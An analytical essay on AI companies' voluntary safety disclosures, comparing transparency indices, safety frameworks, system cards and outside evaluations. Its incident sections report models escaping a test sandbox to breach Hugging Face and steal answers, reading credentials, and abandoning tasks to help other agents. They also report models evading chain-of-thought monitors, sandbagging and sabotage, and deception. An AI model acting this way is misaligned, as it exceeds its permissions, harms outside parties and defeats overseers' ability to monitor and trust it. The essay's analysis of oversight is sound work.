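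Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's usage filters or monitoring. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their detailed results. Scoring Palantir, a data-analysis company, at 0 percent rather than 100 percent would account for the difference. With Palantir at 0 percent, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

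There are good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and several signatories do little model development of their own. But the need for secrecy doesn't seem to explain all of the missing disclosures. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies described how they protected their weights, and attributed some of the improvement to new disclosures that companies made for the index. The two studies cover different groups of companies, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, some companies apparently had information they could safely publish and needed only to be asked for it specifically. This is modest evidence that companies will disclose voluntarily, at least when a company has little to lose by answering.

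Wang and colleagues also compared their scores with companies' own claims to have kept the commitments, and disagreed with some of those claims. Salesforce, which makes business software, said its rewards programme for finding security flaws met the commitment on outside reporting, but didn't say the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publications about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only if a company had shared more than it had made public.

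### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored what 12 companies promise to do in future, whereas the White House study covered what companies had done about past promises. They rated each company's safety framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent, if the framework didn't mention the subject, to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

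Overall scores in SaferAI's study ranged from 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI came second with 33 percent. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24 percent, although SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

These figures are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and they didn't score an airline or a nuclear operator for comparison. An imaginary company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 51 percent, which is a better guide to what AI companies could manage. A company that calls any single commitment behind that score impractical has to explain why a competitor was able to make it. But the score doesn't show that one company could make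 all of these commitments at once.

Most of the criteria concern managing risk, but a few directly concern disclosure. Scores for commitments to share safety test results ranged from 0 to 77 percent. Anthropic scored highest, for promising summaries to the public and fuller information to its board and to governments. Google DeepMind got 43 percent for "aiming" to tell governments about a model that posed a serious risk to the public, but it did not promise to publish the results. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

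A framework can let a company decide later how much to disclose, and the company can also change the framework. xAI's draft named specific capability thresholds that the final version removed. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had weakened between versions, and they note that companies often don't list their changes or explain them. Someone who reads only the current version wouldn't know that the company had once promised more.

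### Who answers a questionnaire

The most recent of these comparisons is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 for 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

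| Company | Grade for information sharing | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | No |
| xAI | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D- | No |
| Mistral | D- | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher on information sharing than in any other area, but none got above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The reviewers evidently thought these companies were better at describing their efforts than at making them adequate. They had to rely mainly on public information and the companies' own answers, so the low grades are some evidence that leading developers do not conceal their weaknesses.

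Some of those answers were unflattering. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside tests related to its internal deployment, and it told the institute that the tests were completed only after a period of broad internal use. A company that cared only about its grade might have left this out, because the reviewers criticised OpenAI for the delay but could say much less about companies that had not described their practice.

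xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began, which suggests that a company's cooperation in one year is no guarantee for the next. Answering was also one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so the two columns of the table are not independent.

The grade covers more than disclosure, so a company could publish every test result and still lose marks. The indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a description of how it wants the model to behave. Anthropic was the only company to publish both. The indicators also include whether a company supports AI safety laws and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

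The Future of Life Institute points out that Chinese companies work under binding rules and deal with regulators through other channels, which may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary commitments. They may also tell their government things they don't tell the public, so their grades are harder to interpret. For Western companies, some of what the reviewers read was no longer voluntary, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026, five months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The other three studies rely mostly on older material, so they are better evidence of what companies disclose when no law requires it.

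### Published statements and the truth

None of the four studies checks whether companies' disclosures are true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that describes good practices poorly. Stelling and colleagues face the same difficulty with promises. They gave xAI credit for promising to share its evaluation results, although the company had released Grok 4 without a model card.

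Most scoring would also miss selective disclosure. If the hypothetical Northmoor had published its card on time, it could have earned the same point for publishing only its five reassuring biological tests as a company that published all six. A zero means the researchers found no adequate statement, but a company may earn a point by publishing only the favourable part.

Companies can also tailor their disclosures to the index. In 2025 Wan and colleagues gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost every answer from IBM followed the sample's format. After the researchers sent out initial scores, companies clarified or added to their disclosures, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. Some of this gap probably reflects effort rather than openness, since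 a company's own staff know where to find the information.

To test that explanation, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company could satisfy only with something already public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Preparing a report should make little difference to these, but companies that had prepared one still averaged 4.6 points out of 6, against 3.5 for the others. The companies that took part therefore do seem to be more open in general, but by less than their total scores suggest, since the gap on these six indicators was much smaller than the overall gap.

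If a company publishes useful information only to raise its score on an index, the public still benefits. But the company may put its effort into whatever the index counts and neglect the rest, a danger that hospital report cards share. An indicator based on whether a company published a risk evaluation gives it no reason to choose a difficult test. Harder indicators would help, but they would make scores from different years less comparable.

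### Why some companies disclose far more than others

Stanford HAI's announcement attributes the differences in transparency mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise it, "rather than industry-wide incentives (or disincentives)". The argument is that IBM couldn't have scored 95 if competition forced AI companies to be secretive, and xAI couldn't have scored 14 if the market forced them to be open.

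This is a good argument against the idea that all AI companies face the same overwhelming pressure, but a weaker one against the idea that incentives matter, because the companies' incentives differ. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon mainly sell AI to other businesses, and they averaged 68. The seven companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. All four business sellers also prepared their own reports, which raises scores, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because Google, Meta and OpenAI prepared reports too and averaged only 36.

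Some companies also have more to lose from disclosure than others. IBM said it had spent about $10 million on its model, and publishing its methods is unlikely to lose it a lead over Google or OpenAI. Companies at the frontier have more to protect. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. Google said exact figures could give competitors an idea of its methods, and Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. These explanations may be partly excuses, but they describe the competitive harm that economists would expect disclosure to cause.

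Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five finished near the middle, with totals between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. This explanation relies on incentives, which is somewhat at odds with the claim that choice matters more.

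The role of choice is easier to see when companies in similar positions disclose different amounts. Anthropic and xAI both develop advanced models and sell to consumers and businesses. Neither prepared a report for the 2025 transparency index, but Anthropic earned 7 of the 10 points for risks and safeguards, and xAI earned none. Anthropic also scored well above xAI in the safety framework study and the AI Safety Index, the only other studies that scored both companies.

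| Company | Transparency index | White House commitments | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 80% | 34% | B+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 83% | 33% | B- |
| Google | 41 | 77% | 20% | B- |
| Meta | 31 | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | 14 | not a signatory | 16% | D |

Even here, choice and incentive are hard to separate. Anthropic may expect a reputation for safety to help it win customers or recruit researchers, while xAI may expect less benefit from one. If so, the two companies have made different judgements about what sort of business to be, and competition alone didn't determine those judgements. There are too few companies, and they differ in too many ways, to calculate how much of the variation comes from choice.

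If Stanford HAI is right that companies' choices matter most, that would weaken the signatories' reasoning, which relies mainly on financial incentives. It would weaken their conclusion much less, because companies can change their minds and so cannot all be relied upon to share what they know. Of the six companies that appeared in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta ranked last and OpenAI second to last. Changes to the indicators may have contributed to this, but they applied equally to Anthropic, which rose from fourth to second.

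The scores also show little sign of unraveling, in which customers and investors treat silence as bad news and so put pressure on less open companies to catch up with more open ones. The gap between IBM and Meta grew from 4 points in 2024 to 64 points a year later.

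## What companies published and withheld: releases and incidents

Individual releases and incidents are better evidence than scoring studies of how a company behaves when a particular finding would hurt it, but they are a biased sample. Outsiders never hear of findings that companies successfully withhold, so we can't calculate from the known cases how often companies disclose. According to the incentive argument, commercial interest leads companies to withhold safety information. A disclosure is strong evidence against this if the company could easily have kept quiet and gained little by speaking, but much weaker evidence if the news was about to come out anyway or helped to sell a product.

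### Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders patch the software in which the model had found flaws. Most people couldn't use the model, but Anthropic published two documents about it that day. The *System Card* (2026) describes the model and its tests, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that the model itself might misbehave.

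Anthropic could have kept most of this from the public for some time. Keeping all of it secret would have been harder because, according to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Getting them fixed meant telling many other organisations, any of which might have talked. But those organisations could fix their software without knowing how the model behaved in Anthropic's tests.

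Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a less flattering explanation for the announcement, which he called "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing it to building a bomb and then selling a $100 million shelter to hand-picked customers. He also suggested that fear helps to justify leaving AI in the hands of a few people who consider themselves trustworthy.

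Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had his own reasons to belittle the warning. But he was right that it could bring in business, since Anthropic was offering the model to a small group of companies and the model's danger was also its selling point. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving selected security professionals access to its models, although Ding notes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. A company would have made Anthropic's announcement whether it sincerely wanted to warn people or wanted to advertise, so the announcement fits both sides of the argument.

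But marketing doesn't explain everything Anthropic published. Three days after the announcement, it amended the risk report to clarify that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. The correction made a safeguard look less thoroughly tested and would not have led any customer to pay more, so it is a small piece of evidence against the incentive argument.

Anthropic may also have been penalised for its candour. In June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. The model stayed offline for 18 days. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a case of a company's warnings being used against it. If that is right, other developers have learned that publicising a danger can get their product suspended. But according to the Future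 of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, so officials may have been responding to what the models could do, which they might have discovered without Anthropic's warnings.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the test answers. The timeline below draws mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and takes the press events from Fortune (2026).

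| Date in 2026 | Who knew or disclosed what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some unauthorised internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens an internal security incident after an outage, and later resumes testing |
| 11 July | The models start running code on Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
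| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 23 July | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoids journalists' questions about the incident |
| 24 July | OpenAI promises a technical report but gives no date |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds details and names two outside investigators |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and the investigators publish theirs |

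OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, a day after making the connection, and no rule seems to have required it to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure requirements. But staying silent would have been risky, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI while reconstructing it. Even if OpenAI had told Hugging Face privately, Hugging Face could have published the information. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if no outsider had noticed anything.

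Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, counted the delay from the start of the intrusion. OpenAI says its monitoring didn't flag the suspicious activity until 19 July, which would mean that most of the delay passed before it knew what its models had done. If so, OpenAI was slow to detect the problem rather than slow to admit it. Economists' models of disclosure usually assume that a firm knows the quality of its own product, an assumption that wouldn't hold here.

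The events before 16 July are more revealing, because only OpenAI could see them. One of its teams had noticed the warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents' messages meant. The public heard about the May observations three months later. OpenAI may have said nothing because nobody senior understood the problem, or because companies rarely announce faults that have hurt nobody outside the company. Either way, the public learned about a serious failure in internal testing only after there was an outside victim.

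After admitting involvement, OpenAI published a lot of information that Hugging Face could not have found on its own. It acknowledged the missed signs and reported that cheating had become more common during a training run, which had reinforced the behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also read 956 secrets, such as access credentials, stored in OpenAI's own systems. These disclosures were unflattering to OpenAI. Leaving out something important would have been risky, because the investigators, METR and Redwood Research, were publishing a separate report on the models' behaviour, but OpenAI had agreed to let them publish it. This part of the case counts moderately against the incentive argument.

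The early disclosures were less complete. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and described models that were "hyperfocused" on solving a test. By August it described agents that had sometimes abandoned their own tasks to help a group, and it traced the behaviour to training in May. This change could easily reflect progress in the investigation, but the company was also under pressure. Executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more information, and Fortune (2026) observed that details were coming out piecemeal. The full report took 36 days, which doesn't seem long for an investigation of this size.

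OpenAI also stood to gain from speaking quickly, because it could present the event as a "warning shot" for the whole industry as well as a failure of its own controls. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked it for its collaboration. Some security experts were more critical, and one told TechCrunch that the episode was a control failure because the models had not been fully contained.

In the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said that their models, too, had broken into real systems during testing. This looks a little like unraveling, in which one company's openness makes it harder for others to stay silent or less embarrassing for them to disclose. But the timing also fits the incentive argument if either company knew about its incidents before July and waited until OpenAI had received the worst of the publicity. If a company found its incidents only by searching its records after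 OpenAI's announcement, it disclosed them promptly.

### The "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, a forthcoming model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

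OpenAI could easily have waited, since Astra was still unreleased and had harmed no one outside the company. Instead, it gave almost four weeks' notice before launching the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating two days before the launch. OpenAI also said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

The benefits to OpenAI resemble those Altman had attributed to Anthropic. The company reported that Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, and it reserved the most advanced cybersecurity features for selected testers. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI promoted Astra at launch as the world's most intelligent and aligned model. In November OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised model for security teams. The August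 announcement also came 17 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, when it badly needed to look careful. The rating, like the Mythos announcement, is consistent with both explanations.

OpenAI's disclosure of another finding about Astra is harder to explain commercially. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor because it was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

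This finding reflected badly on a safeguard OpenAI relies on, and outsiders would have struggled to discover it. It offers customers nothing and might help a competitor or critic. Yet OpenAI listed it in plain language among the seven most important points about the launch, instead of leaving it deep in the full report. The company softened the finding by stressing that the tests were adversarial and that Astra broke fewer rules overall, but both points are relevant. Of the disclosures in these cases, this one is the clearest evidence against the claim that companies withhold whatever hurts them.

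A company has less reason to hide a model's faults once it has a replacement to sell, as OpenAI's comparisons of Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggest. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard problem. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI published Sol's alarming result when it could present it alongside a better one for a new product. But the test drew on what OpenAI had learned from the July incident, so the company could hardly have published the result much earlier, and the timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

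On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its account of these results. The change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that it added details on how the temptation test related to Astra's training, and a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. People who read the card on launch day got a more reassuring impression. OpenAI deserves credit for the revision, particularly because it listed the changes, but companies get most of their press coverage at launch, and few readers return to a card a week later.

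### The model that OpenAI shelved

Companies publish system cards when they release models, so the public may never see the test results that lead a company to cancel a release. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

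OpenAI published about 50 pages on alignment and monitoring for GPT-6 Astra, which it released. For the failed successor, the public at first had only a brief verdict from the company and a newspaper's description of the problem, and neither included figures showing how much worse the model was. The change log for the GPT-6 Astra card has entries up to 29 September, and none mentions the successor.

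OpenAI gave up a product launch here, which is evidence against the cruder incentive argument that companies release whatever they can sell. It handled the launch decision better than it handled disclosure. The case somewhat supports the narrower claim that companies share less when they have no product to launch, although a company may also need time to understand a failed test before describing it properly. Knowing why a frontier model failed would help other developers avoid the same mistake. If OpenAI kept using the model internally, the public would also learn what kind of system the company was still running.

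### Late and missing reports in 2025

The releases of 2025 are a better test of voluntary disclosure because they predate SB 53. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It had promised, both to the US government and at the international Seoul summit, to report on its models' capabilities, limitations and risks. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published one a week later.

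When the card finally appeared, a governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune. Google said it would publish one fuller safety report for each family of models. It later published more. In July, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's reporting on the model's biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed, with numerical results. Anthropic had devoted 16 pages to those risks for Claude 4 Opus, and DeepSeek had published nothing on them for R1.

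Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, so it could have published at least some results at launch. It probably launched the model as soon as the product was ready and let the report wait; the delay doesn't imply that the results were bad. The delay still supports the incentive argument, because a company under less pressure to launch could have waited for its report. Customers used the model for weeks without the information Google had promised, and there is no sign that Google lost sales over it.

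OpenAI said it published no safety report with GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". This reason is fair up to a point, since a full report would tell readers little if the model added no dangerous capability to those of earlier, well-documented models. But OpenAI decided for itself what counted as a frontier model, and readers needed the kind of test results a report would have contained to check that decision. The omission is consistent with OpenAI either sensibly saving effort or using the label as a convenient exemption.

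Meta's card for Llama 4, released at about the same time, was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism, so the problem went beyond one company's missed deadline.

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, which Stelling and colleagues noted in their study of safety frameworks, is a stronger case for the incentive argument. Grok 4 was the company's most advanced model, so xAI could not have used OpenAI's excuse. Two months later it did publish a card for a cheaper variant, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which reports tests that the company carried out before release. That suggests a company can start disclosing after an embarrassing omission, and that it already had much of the necessary testing in place or could set it up quickly.

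A later case at xAI shows how disclosure can fail to restrain a company. In August 2025, xAI committed in its safety framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. Its next disputed model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. Outsiders could see that Grok Code Fast 1's score exceeded the limit, but xAI faced no penalty.

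Gallagher, who works with the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, also describes a dispute over Google's Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. On 12 February 2026, Google released a Deep Think update that scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a Google spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said that Google had done additional evaluations and that these confirmed the update was safe.

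A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would mean people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. This is plausible but unproven. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public list, contains a card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but no separate card for the 2026 version. If Google did run extra evaluations, readers of the list would have no obvious way to find them.

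It can be difficult to establish from the same list whether a card was late, because the list gives the date on which Google published or last updated each card. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears under 27 June 2025, long after both its release and the publication of its first card. On 30 September 2026, Google gave a limited group access to Gemini 4 Argon and withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The list dates Argon's card 13 October, the same day as the safety announcement *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A reader can't tell from that date alone whether the first users had an earlier version of the card.

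### What the 2026 system cards contain

By mid-2026, the main American developers were publishing far more with their most advanced models than Google had with Gemini 2.5 Pro. California now requires some of this reporting, but the documents still show what companies choose to disclose. Companies decide how much space to give each subject and often publish more detail than a summary would need.

The companies also divide the material differently. OpenAI puts most of it into one system card. Anthropic published a separate risk report for Mythos Preview. Google splits it between a short model card and longer documents such as the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

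| Document | Date | How it uses its space |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview system card and risk report | 7 April 2026 | One document covers the model's tests, and the other covers risks from its own misbehaviour |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash model card | 13 August 2026 | A brief overview that refers readers to the previous model's card for some information |
| GPT-6 Astra system card | 3 September 2026 | About 23 pages on alignment, 27 on monitoring and less than one on internal use, with the section on severe risks starting on page 71 |
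| Gemini 4 Argon safety and security report | October 2026 | About 5 pages on safeguards and 10 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse |

The page counts are better evidence of priorities than of candour. OpenAI devoted 27 pages to how well it could monitor Astra, which is one of the model's weaknesses, so the length here reflects a willingness to explain bad news. The section on internal deployment is less than a page long, although OpenAI's July incident had happened inside the company. It describes new safeguards, such as encryption and monitors that can alert staff to stop the model, but leaves out most of what Charnock and colleagues thought companies should report. Other parts of the card contain some relevant evidence, including a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

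Google's report on Argon has sections on independent outside testing and on whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately underperform, subjects that would have been easy to omit. Google's cards for its smaller models are much less detailed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* mentions general limitations, says that the company has strengthened its defences, and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about limitations and acceptable use. This avoids repeating a card published only three weeks earlier, but readers can't tell from the new card whether the newer model has any limitations that the older one lacks.

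*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* finds that the leading companies' documents commonly condense test evidence into scorecards, labels and short verdicts, then connect these to a threshold in the company's own policy. This makes the evidence easier to read, but a reader who sees only that a model is "below the threshold" can't judge how close it came.

Where a company places an awkward fact also matters. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the model's High rating in cybersecurity. On page 29, according to Gallagher, it acknowledged that these measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. In its defense, OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Critics found the disclosure, but a reader who stopped at the introduction would have got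 the wrong impression. In the laboratory experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders profited from this sort of truthful but hard-to-read reporting. Seven months later, OpenAI instead put Astra's monitoring problem in the opening summary.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous limits, and that some had made their commitments depend on what competitors did.

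These clauses are good evidence that competition affects how much protection companies are willing to promise. They are weaker evidence about disclosure, because a company that publishes such a clause is openly admitting that it might lower its safeguards. OpenAI also promises to announce any adjustment, which it might otherwise prefer not to disclose. But a company that ties its safeguards to a competitor's needs to know what the competitor's safeguards are. If the competitor publishes little, the company could wrongly assume that those safeguards are weak and lower its own standards.

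Google's position is milder. According to a ConductAtlas summary, Google DeepMind expects its security measures to have their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This describes a limit on what one company can achieve and is not necessarily an excuse for doing less. Google also admits in the framework that some of its monitoring tools are still being developed. In April 2026, Google released version 3.1 of the framework, its first update without a press release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* nevertheless describes the update as an improvement overall, though it still leaves Google to rely mainly on its own judgement.

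Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

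Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with promises of more reporting, including regular public reports on the risks of its models. The Future of Life Institute also credits the current policy with commitments to third-party audits, although it wants Anthropic to restore the pause. The revision strongly supports the signatories' view that commercial pressure weakens voluntary safety measures when those measures restrict a company's conduct. But it is evidence against that view for disclosure, because Anthropic apparently found it easier to keep publishing than to keep a promise to pause.

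The two might be connected. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under a strict rule, finding that a model was dangerous could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. The more a finding would hold a company back, the more tempted the company is to interpret an ambiguous test favourably, and if it does, it has no alarming result to disclose.

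On Karnofsky's account, weakening the rule made honest reporting less burdensome. Less than two months later, Anthropic announced the dangers of Mythos Preview. The sequence fits his explanation, but a single case can't confirm it, and the marketing value of the announcement may have mattered more. Polinsky and Shavell's model has a similar trade-off: a duty to publish bad results makes firms less willing to test. In Anthropic's case, the burden came from a duty to act on the results.

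Karnofsky also said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. He was in a good position to know, but he was defending a policy change at his own company. Outsiders can't check his view from the published cards, because they would need to see the borderline results and how Anthropic's staff interpreted them.

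## Outside testers admitted by invitation

An assessor could check Karnofsky's view by reading the borderline results and questioning the staff who interpreted them. Readers usually can't verify a company's statement that its tests were reassuring, but an outsider with access can compare it with the records. That makes the information verifiable, at least for readers who trust the outsider.

To verify a company's account of its safety measures and risks, an assessor needs access to the model, including unreleased versions and the raw chain of thought. It also needs internal documents such as training records, enough time to follow up on what it finds, and freedom to publish conclusions the company dislikes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds expertise and independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. An assessor that sees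 everything but can publish nothing may help the company fix its problems, but the public must still rely on the company's own account.

### Reviews before the autumn of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

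An outside review can also expose weak reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with additional non-public material and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report.

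Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR wrote a second review to match the expected changes. METR published both reviews and recommended the original review so readers could see Anthropic's initial errors.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Altman promised the same at OpenAI after both Anthropic's pledge and the public alarm over the Hugging Face intrusion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Competition seems to have pushed OpenAI towards openness, at least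 in what it promised.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. They include Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI and so has a commercial interest in businesses trusting it.

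OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers), Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). The table compares three of the agreements. Its information on the two at OpenAI comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

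| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, on a continuing basis | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests |
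| Redactions | Narrow ones, with no veto over the report | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

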